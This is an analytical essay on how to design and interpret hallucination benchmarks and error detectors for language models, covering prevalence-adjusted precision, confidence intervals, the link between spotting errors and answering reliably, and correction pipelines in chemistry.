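In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that specialists should help design a test from the start instead of reviewing it at the end. They also want tests that developers can run repeatedly while building a model, and whose questions, code and scores anyone can inspect.

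Their evidence is a small case study with 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political scientist and a physician supplied expert answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and an automated system scored all the answers on a set of hallucination measures. It scored the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than the model's, mainly because they contained about three times as many factual claims by the system's count (14.9 against 5.0). The physician's answers also contained no references to evidence, and when the researchers pressed for a source, the physician replied "med school". The model's answers averaged 1.8 references.

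The case study shows that counting claims and citations is a poor way to measure truth. It is weaker evidence for involving specialists early, because Norman and colleagues did not build a second test that way to see whether the scores improved. The study also relied on one physician and a model that was already old in 2025, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine.

Their definition of a hallucination has a problem similar to that of the automated scores. It covers any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified, and "unverified" includes statements that cite no source. If a model had produced the physician's answers word for word, many could count as hallucinations even if all of them were true. For a test of truth, it would be better to record missing citations separately.

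The exemption for qualified statements is more useful. Norman and colleagues point out that questions about voting rules usually have one answer fixed by law, while a doctor often has several possible diagnoses until the test results arrive. Until then, "this could be psoriatic arthritis" can be a good answer even if "this is psoriatic arthritis" would be too certain. A hallucination test that follows this rule should also check that the doubt is warranted, because otherwise a model could avoid being marked wrong by adding "could" to every claim.

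One objection to using specialists is cost. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often charge several hundred dollars an hour, but argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the results. At $300 an hour and SciHal's rate of seven minutes per claim, one specialist's labels for 1,000 claims would cost about $35,000. A large AI company could afford that, though a university group might struggle to.

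Reuse has limits, because a public test can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores would then partly reflect memorisation. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors to hold back their solutions for this reason, but one appeared in print soon after the experiments. A compromise is to publish most items with their labels and hide the labels of a test portion, as the SciHal organisers did with 1,000 claims.

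## What a balanced score says about a detector in use

Even with perfect labels, a balanced test measures a detector under unusual conditions, because half of the answers contain errors. GPT-4, by comparison, made errors in about 5% of its answers to RAGTruth's questions. A chemist using a detector with a chatbot mainly wants to know how often a warning is justified, which a balanced score doesn't directly show.

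### Why builders balance their tests

On a balanced test, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so it is easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues measured 49% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for Gemma-3-1B, both close to guessing. If only 5% of the answers had errors, however, a program that marked every answer as correct would be 95% accurate.

A balanced test also measures both missed hallucinations and false alarms on many items. A balanced set of 1,000 answers has 500 hallucinated ones and 500 clean ones, while a random sample of 1,000 with a 5% error rate has only 50 hallucinated ones. If a detector catches 90% of the hallucinated answers, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points with 500 such answers and about 8 with 50.

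Balancing the test set also saves expert time. At seven minutes an answer, specialists need about 117 hours to label a balanced set of 1,000 answers, but they would need about 1,200 hours to find 500 natural errors if these were as rare as GPT-4's.

### How often a flag is right

Three quantities determine how often a detector's flags are right. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of clean answers that it does not flag, so a specificity of 90% means false alarms on 10% of clean answers. Prevalence is the share of all answers that contain a hallucination.

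Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The detector flags 45 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 clean ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags are right, or 32%. In general:

share of flags that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

This share is the detector's precision. The table applies the formula to the same detector at three prevalences:

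| Measure | 50% of answers wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| F1 of a program that flags everything | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of a program that passes everything | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When errors are rare, specificity affects precision far more than sensitivity does. At a prevalence of 5%, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% improves precision only from 32% to 34%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% improves it to 83%. Even 99% specificity may not be enough when errors are rarer still. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of ways to identify AI-made images and video, gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 1% of the items are synthetic,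 only about 48% of its flags are right.

A detector with 32% precision can still be useful. A specialist who reads only the 140 flagged answers finds 45 of the 50 errors in about 16 hours, instead of spending 117 hours on all 1,000. But a program that deleted every flagged answer would remove 95 good answers along with 45 bad ones. The review of synthetic media likewise recommends using detection to trigger a closer look.

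Builders can seldom check such a projection, because they don't know which flags are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could check one for a program that looks for the effects of economic announcements in share-index prices, because official calendars record the announcement dates. They ran the program on three sets of dates. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and about 10% of the sets, and the program's precision was 100%, 91% and 18% respectively. For the third set, the formula predicted 17.7%, whereas the average of the first two results was about 95%.

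A balanced hallucination test is a much better starting point than a set made up almost entirely of hallucinated answers, because the builder can measure false alarms on its clean half. The builder still has to adjust the balanced score for how often hallucinations occur in use.

### Scores that change with prevalence

In the table above, F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.47 between the first two columns, although the detector is no worse. Lower prevalence also explains the whole drop in F1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompted judge that Chen and colleagues tested, from 0.83 on HaluEval to 0.62 on RAGTruth. With the same sensitivity and specificity as on HaluEval, it would have scored 0.59 at RAGTruth's prevalence.

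Prevalence can also change which detector looks best. The next table projects results from Wang and colleagues to a setting where 5% of answers are wrong. The specificities follow from the published accuracy and recall, assuming half the answers were altered.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1, balanced test | F1 at 5% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 8% |
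| Gemma-3-27B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 11% |

Llama has the best F1 on the balanced test but the worst when only 5% of answers contain hallucinations, because it flags more than half of the clean answers. The other three detectors score too close together at 5% to separate. None of the four would be much use to a reader, since flagging answers at random would be right 5% of the time.

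*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that check whether scientific papers' references are real. Just over half of the references in its main test set were hallucinated. On that set, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73 against 0.63), but it wrongly flagged 70% of the genuine references, while Gemini wrongly flagged only 5%. If 2% of references were hallucinated, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right and fewer than 3% of DeepSeek's. About 11% of the flags from Claude Opus 4.7, which had an F1 of 0.89, would be right.

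Kim and colleagues consider a 2% rate of hallucinated references realistic for a conference, but it may be too high. They cite an audit that found hallucinated references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers, or about 1%. A paper has dozens of references, so unless the audit missed most of the hallucinated ones, their share of all references would be far below 2% and precision would be lower still.

How detectors rank by precision depends only on the ratio of each detector's sensitivity to its false-alarm rate, not on prevalence. A balanced test can therefore show which detector's flags are more trustworthy, but not how trustworthy those flags will be in use.

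### When sensitivity and specificity change as well

Sensitivity and specificity depend on what the wrong and clean answers are like, though not on how many answers are wrong. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test by Kim and colleagues, and 76% in a set of newer papers, many of them probably published after its training data ended. A model that flags unfamiliar work as invented would be a poor choice for a fast-moving science, even if its specificity on older literature were high.

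The false-alarm rate also depends on how the instructions are worded. When Kim and colleagues tried four prompts on four models, each model's rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking barely changed. The rate can also change over time under the same model name. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-alarm rate of 7% on the main test set in May 2026 and 15% in September.

The share-price program's sensitivity changed with the type of news. It caught 90% of the central bank's interest-rate announcements but only about two-thirds of the reports on jobs and inflation, going by the counts that Huang and colleagues published. Their prediction for the third set was accurate, but it used the sensitivity measured on that set, which someone making a forecast would not have had.

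In a hallucination test, the formula therefore corrects for the number of errors but not for their kind. If construction artefacts make inserted errors easier to spot than real ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high and every projection from it will be too optimistic.

### From statements to whole answers

Many detectors judge one statement at a time, and a low false-alarm rate per statement can become a high one per answer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct statements, and an answer contains ten statements, all correct. If false alarms are independent, the chance of no flag is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the detector wrongly flags about 40% of such answers. To keep that figure at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one correct statement in 200.

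Prevalence also rises when the unit is a whole answer instead of a statement. If 1% of statements are wrong, about 10% of ten-statement answers contain an error. With a sensitivity of 90% per statement, about 15% of flagged statements would be wrong, and about 20% of flagged answers would contain an error somewhere. Both figures describe the same detector on the same text, so a report has to state whether it counted statements or answers.

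False alarms are probably not independent, because a detector that performs poorly on a topic may flag several statements in one answer and none in the next. If all the false alarms fell in the same few answers, only about 5% of clean answers would contain one. The true share should lie between 5% and 40%, and a builder can measure it by counting the clean answers with at least one flag.

Even a strong model may wrongly flag most answers that contain no hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 15.8% per detail for Claude Sonnet 4. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one detail in 82% of such answers with ten details.

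### How much of a score is luck

A test set is a sample of all the questions that the builder could have asked, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. For independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 items and 9 points on 100 items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 points, so the margin is about 8 points.

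Benchmarks often have too few items per scientific subfield to rank models. ReFACT, for example, has about 100 pairs per field. If two models each score around 70% on separate samples of 100 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. A gap between 75% in chemistry and 68% in physics may come only from the choice of questions.

Models usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so has little effect on the difference. If two models have similar accuracy and exactly one of them is right on 20% of 1,000 items, the margin of error on their difference is just under 3 points. It would be 4 points if each model had answered a separate set of 1,000.

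The margin-of-error formula assumes independent items, but the two versions of an answer are not independent. A detector that ignores the facts and labels both versions the same scores exactly 50% on any set of pairs, with no sampling error. Another detector might get both versions right on topics it handles well and both wrong on other topics. Then 1,000 items carry only as much information as 500, and a 3-point margin grows to 4. Treating each pair as one unit gives the right margin in both cases.

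Questions from the same paper or textbook chapter cause a similar problem. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating related items as a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for one model and for comparisons between two. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites a finding that the clustered error can be more than three times the simple one. It also warns that when a model's output varies randomly, its scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

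Small samples are especially harmful when a builder projects results to a low prevalence. If a detector passes 450 of 500 clean answers, its true specificity is probably between 87% and 92%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 5%, its precision could be anywhere from 27% to 38%. If it passes 45 of 50 clean answers in one subfield, the range for precision is 18% to 52%. Even a detector with no false alarms on 50 clean answers could have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. A builder who expects errors to be rare should therefore add clean answers beyond the balanced set and use them only to measure specificity.

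### The same detectors on different data

The benchmark by Huang and Lane shows how much results depend on the data. The share of hallucinated words in its 6,461 examples ranges from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in the old BBC summaries. The table gives span F1 scores on four parts of it:

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | Translations | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
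| Share of words hallucinated | 4% | 3% | 14% | 23% |
| RAGTruth's own detector | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| PsiloQA's detector | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to judge | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth did well on its data and much worse on other data. RAGTruth's detector had the best average over all six tasks in the benchmark, at 0.52, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. On the three tasks that include no RAGTruth data, RAGTruth's detector averaged 0.37 and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.45.

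The scoring also partly explains the high scores on RAGTruth. A detector seems to get a full score on a clean answer if it flags nothing and zero if it flags any of it. About 82% of the answers to RAGTruth's test questions are clean, so a program that never flagged a word would score about 0.82, almost the same as LettuceDetect and well above GPT-5-mini. Chen and colleagues' version of Mistral caught 70% of the hallucinated answers in that test and passed 91% of the clean ones, so training on RAGTruth does teach a detector something about errors. But some of the advantage in the table probably comes from learning that errors are rare.

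By contrast, PsiloQA's detector learned to mark too much text from training examples that were 96% hallucinated. On the biographies, its recall was 0.99 and its precision was 0.24. Since 23% of the words were wrong, it must have marked nearly the whole text. Its F1 of 0.36 was still the second best of the five span-level detectors on that task, although marking every word would have scored about 0.37.

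Having a model reason before it answers can improve specificity without new training data. On clean answers, the small model Qwen3-4B had an average score of 0.13 when it answered immediately and 0.67 when it reasoned first. If the scoring works as described, the model went from passing about one clean answer in eight to passing two in three.

### Error rates in science

A builder who wants to project a score needs to know how common errors are, and published error rates can be a poor guide. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) had four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answer 50 questions from each of three collections, giving 200 answers per collection. A program labelled the answers by comparing them with stored correct ones. The error rate was 93% in the collection that Cherif calls scientific, 74% on general questions from Google searches and 2.5% in the collection called commonsense.

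The "scientific" collection is TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The "commonsense" one is ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science. The models were therefore wrong on 93% of questions designed to mislead and 2.5% of ordinary multiple-choice science questions. Neither figure measures how often a current model errs when a researcher asks about a reaction mechanism.

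Cherif also chose a flagging threshold for each detection method on one collection and tested it on the others. Thresholds chosen on either of the two collections with high error rates gave an average F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.82 on the search questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging everything would have scored 0.96, 0.85 and 0.05, so the F1 scores mostly reflect how many errors each collection contains.

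AUC, the ranking measure used in the HalluScoring competition, doesn't depend on prevalence, but estimating it reliably takes enough errors. The best AUC on ARC-Challenge was 0.93, based on five hallucinated answers, all from one model, SmolLM2. On that model's answers alone, the same method had an AUC of 0.78, so part of the 0.93 came from telling SmolLM2's answers apart from those of the other models.

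### What a report should include

A useful report gives sensitivity and specificity separately, each with its confidence interval and the number of items used to calculate it. It states the unit scored (statement or answer), the exact prompt and the date of the test, since each of these can change the result. It also gives the scores of a program that flags everything and a program that flags nothing.

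The prevalence estimate should come from the setting where people will use the detector. Specialists could label 200 randomly chosen answers from that setting in about 23 hours. If they find errors in ten, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 9%. A quicker way to estimate prevalence is to use the correction that Liao and colleagues applied to their machine judge. If a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 14% of answers, the implied prevalence is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%. This works only if sensitivity and specificity are still 90% in the new setting.

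Because the estimate is uncertain, the report should show results for several prevalences. For a detector that caught 450 of 500 hallucinated answers and passed 450 of 500 clean ones, the projection could look like this:

| Share of answers with errors | Flags per 1,000 answers | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 18 | 2 | 16% (12–19%) |
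| 5% | 140 | 45 | 5 | 32% (27–38%) |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 10 | 50% (44–57%) |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in specificity, which matters most here. A laboratory can use the second column to work out how many answers its staff would have to check, and the fourth to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining errors.

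## Does spotting errors show that a model answers reliably?

A balanced score measures how well a model finds errors in finished answers, not how reliably it answers questions itself. Readers may confuse the two because the same chatbot can do both tasks. A model may correctly reject the claim that water expands by 4% on freezing but be unable to supply the right figure, 9%. Conversely, a model that easily answers "9%" may overlook a wrong figure in the middle of a long paragraph.

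### A theorem that links the two

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best theoretical case for a link between spotting errors and answering reliably. It starts from the idea that producing a valid answer implicitly requires judging whether each candidate answer is valid. For example, if nothing in a model separates correct birthdays from incorrect ones, it can't reliably produce the correct ones.

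To make this precise, they define a balanced test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid answers from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are random picks from all the plausible wrong answers. For any such training data and any base model (one trained only to predict text, before the further training that makes it a chatbot), they prove that:

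err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (max |V_c| / min |E_c|) − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong.
- **err_iiv** is the share of items in the balanced test that the model misclassifies.
- **max |V_c| / min |E_c|** is the largest number of valid answers to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so this term is about 0.5%.
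- **δ** measures miscalibration. It takes all the answers that the model rates as likely, and compares how often the model gives them with how often they occur in the training data.

If a model misclassifies 10% of the birthday items and δ is 1%, at least 18% of the birthdays it states must be wrong.

This test classifies answers by the model's probability of producing them, without prompting the model for a verdict. An answer counts as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, which is 1 in 364 for birthdays, and as rejected otherwise.

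The threshold also explains the factor of two. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the wrong dates. Each accepted date has more than a 1-in-364 chance of being its answer, so together they make up more than 10% of its answers. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the valid answers. If it is well calibrated, about 10% of its answers must then fall below the threshold, and nearly all of those are wrong. The model therefore misclassifies 10% of each half of the test, and so 10% overall, but about 20% of its own answers are wrong.

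### What the theorem does not show

A model that does badly on this test must often answer wrongly, but one that does well may still be unreliable.

Suppose a model gives one wrong birthday 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, while the training data always give the right one. The model accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. It misclassifies only about 0.14% of the test, yet 90% of its answers are wrong. The bound still holds, because it is consistent with any error rate when the misclassification rate is this low. δ is zero here because it measures calibration at a single threshold, and a stricter measure would show the model's overconfidence.

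The test misses the problem because its wrong dates are random, while the model keeps making the same mistake. A test with inserted errors has a similar weakness if the model under test would never make those errors.

Tests such as ReFACT also prompt the model for a verdict instead of using its probabilities. A prompted model can reason about the answer first, or misread the instructions, so its verdict may differ from the one its probabilities imply. Most tested models are also chatbots rather than base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small in base models, because ordinary training tends to remove this kind of miscalibration. They reproduce OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Doubling GPT-4o's 33% misclassification rate on ReFACT therefore doesn't show that it answers two-thirds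 of science questions wrongly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A detection score also depends on which facts the test covers. This matters for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that, with enough training data, a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

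Polat and colleagues found that models made many more errors on less familiar chemical compounds. They asked four models for the molecular formulas of compounds in four groups, from well-known substances to rare or recent ones. The pooled error rate rose from 0% in the most familiar group to 58% in the least familiar, which included recent drugs such as sotorasib and lenacapavir. These rates count only answers with a formula the researchers' program could read.

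The 58% combines results from four models that differed widely. Over all the compounds, GPT-5.5 got 1% of formulas wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 10%, DeepSeek v4 Pro 20% and Qwen3-235B 46%. The same pattern appeared when these models gave the half-lives of isotopes. They were right 98% of the time for famous isotopes and 44% of the time for superheavy and exotic ones, with missing answers counted as wrong.

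A detection test built from popular questions, as ReFACT was, probably over-represents familiar facts. A model could do well on it and still be an unreliable source for a chemist who mostly asks about new compounds.

### Evidence and willingness to guess

A model judging an answer may have evidence that the answer's author lacked. GPT-4o did much better on MedHallu when it was given the abstract, but a patient who asks it the same question may not have an abstract to supply. A fair comparison between judging and answering would use the same evidence for both.

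A model can also decline to answer, but most detection tests don't measure this because they require a verdict on every item. Kalai and colleagues describe two models that are identical except that, when unsure, one answers "I don't know" and the other guesses. The model that guesses is wrong more often in use, but it scores higher on any test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

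"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *q* can then expect to gain from answering only if *q* is greater than *t*. The deduction is nine points at a threshold of 90% and three at 75%, although the paper gives two for 75%, which doesn't match its formula.

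### When finding errors improves the answers

Detection can make answers more reliable if something happens after the flag. In the main experiment by Polat and colleagues, their database-checking program gave the model the reference value whenever a value in its answer failed the check, and had it answer again. The error rate after this step is:

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

- **e₀** and **e₁** are the error rates before and after correction.
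- **r_d** is detection recall, the share of wrong values that the program flags and sends back.
- **r_p** is repair success, the share of those values that the model then gets right.
- **φ** is the share of correct values that the program flags by mistake.
- **ρ** is the share of those wrongly flagged values that the model then changes to wrong ones.

For molecular formulas, the initial error rate e₀ was 22%, the detection rate r_d was 82% and the repair rate r_p was 97%. Out of 1,000 formulas, 220 would be wrong. The program would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair about 175 of those, which leaves 45 wrong, or 4.5%. The observed error rate was 4%.

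Polat and colleagues estimated the rates from the same experiments, so this close match mostly shows that their figures are consistent. The calculation also leaves out the second half of the formula, the harm from false alarms, and including it could only raise the prediction.

The formula is more useful for finding the weak step. Models repaired between 80% and 97% of flagged errors for every kind of value tested, but detection recall varied more, from 19% to 94%. Sometimes the obstacle was trivial. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the procedure had no effect on them because the program couldn't read the model's subscripts.

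False alarms did the most damage where a model was already accurate. On 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 100% correct to 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 from 100% to 94.3%. In every case, the program had flagged a correct value and the model had then changed its answer. The drop disappeared after the researchers replaced an outdated reference value and reran the procedure with a confidence check. They attribute this to the new reference value, since the confidence check did not block any corrections.

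#### Flags without the right value

For formation energies, Polat and colleagues added a second detector that used no reference value. Like SelfCheckGPT, it flagged a value if the model's repeated answers disagreed. Where the program could read the values, detection recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or got worse.

One reason was that correct values were as likely to be flagged as wrong ones. The second detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, so the model had many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The other reason was that a flag gave the model no information about the right value. Only 46% of the values the model produced after a flag were correct.

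Disagreement was a better warning sign for the less familiar molecular formulas, where it caught 86% of errors in a separate comparison. Polat and colleagues explain that the models had never learned these formulas, so they gave different wrong answers when asked repeatedly. This is the clearest case against treating error detection as proof of reliability, because disagreement exposed most of the models' errors even though they still couldn't supply the right formula.

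Having a model criticise its own answer without any outside source didn't help either. For formation energies, this corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%.

Correct facts do not guarantee a correct final answer. In 52 tasks that used a formula or formation energy to reach a conclusion, such as calculating a compound's molar mass, correcting the facts alone left accuracy about the same (83% before and 80% after). Accuracy rose to 90% when the program also checked the final result. A detector that judges each statement separately could miss a wrong conclusion drawn from true statements.

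### Measuring the answers directly

Checking a model's own answers to questions is the more direct way to measure reliability. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general models with four that had extra medical training. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6% with plain questions and over 97% when prompted to reason step by step.

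The study concludes that safety comes from reasoning and broad knowledge rather than narrow medical training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size and age. Its results agree with those of MedHallu, where medical models were no better than general ones at detecting errors. But the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they are only weak evidence that models that are better at detecting errors also answer more reliably.

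#### Recent models on factual questions

The testing company Artificial Analysis has tracked how a wide range of models answer factual questions. When it introduced its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in science, health, law, business, software and the humanities. A program based on a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources.

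In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped test questions that had become too easy. By November, the best net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) was 54, compared with 4.8 when the original test launched. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right and wrong equally often scores zero.

The published "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right, so a model can lower it by declining more often. The next table converts the published scores into shares of all questions, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong:

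| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of the models listed, but it was wrong more than four times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Claude, but Gemini would be the better choice for one who wants to avoid false statements.

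Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but by the same calculation it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In the September results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, before the questions changed, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. These figures also average over all the subjects, so a chemist would need the separate results for science.

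#### Conversations and repeated questions

Tests that use short factual questions may understate the errors in longer exchanges. *HalluHard* (2026) has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, so early mistakes can carry over into later answers. A claim counts as hallucinated if its reference fails verification or its content lacks support.

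Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, hallucinating in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search reached 38.2%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Both models have since been overtaken, so these rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The effect of web search probably matters more, since it shows that a model's error rate depends heavily on its tools.

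Reliability also means answering correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but their average fell to 85.8% when success required consistent answers across a whole group. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

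Much of this fall is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent prompts all right about 89% of the time. The exam isn't a hallucination test, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, but the same arithmetic applies when a scientist relies on several answers in one piece of work.

### Scoring the same models on both tasks

These direct measures can't show how well a detection score predicts errors in answers, because they come from different questions and models than the detection tests. Krumdick and colleagues come closer to showing this, as they found that model judges struggle on questions they couldn't answer themselves. This suggests that spotting errors and answering correctly rely on some of the same knowledge, at least for individual questions.

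A direct study would have many models answer the same science questions without evidence, and have specialists mark the answers. Each model would then judge other models' right and wrong answers to those questions, again without evidence. If a model caught 80% of the errors on questions it had answered correctly but 40% on the rest, its detection score would partly reflect its ability to answer the questions.

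Comparing overall scores is harder, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Detection scores could correlate with answer accuracy even if they provided no information beyond what a general knowledge test provides. The study would have to check whether detection scores still predict answer errors among models with similar general ability.

It would also need many models, because with only 20, an observed correlation of 0.6 could reflect a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. Artificial Analysis had scores for 86 models when it introduced the revised benchmark. A detection test on the same 86 models, with questions from the same subjects, would narrow that range to 0.44 to 0.72.
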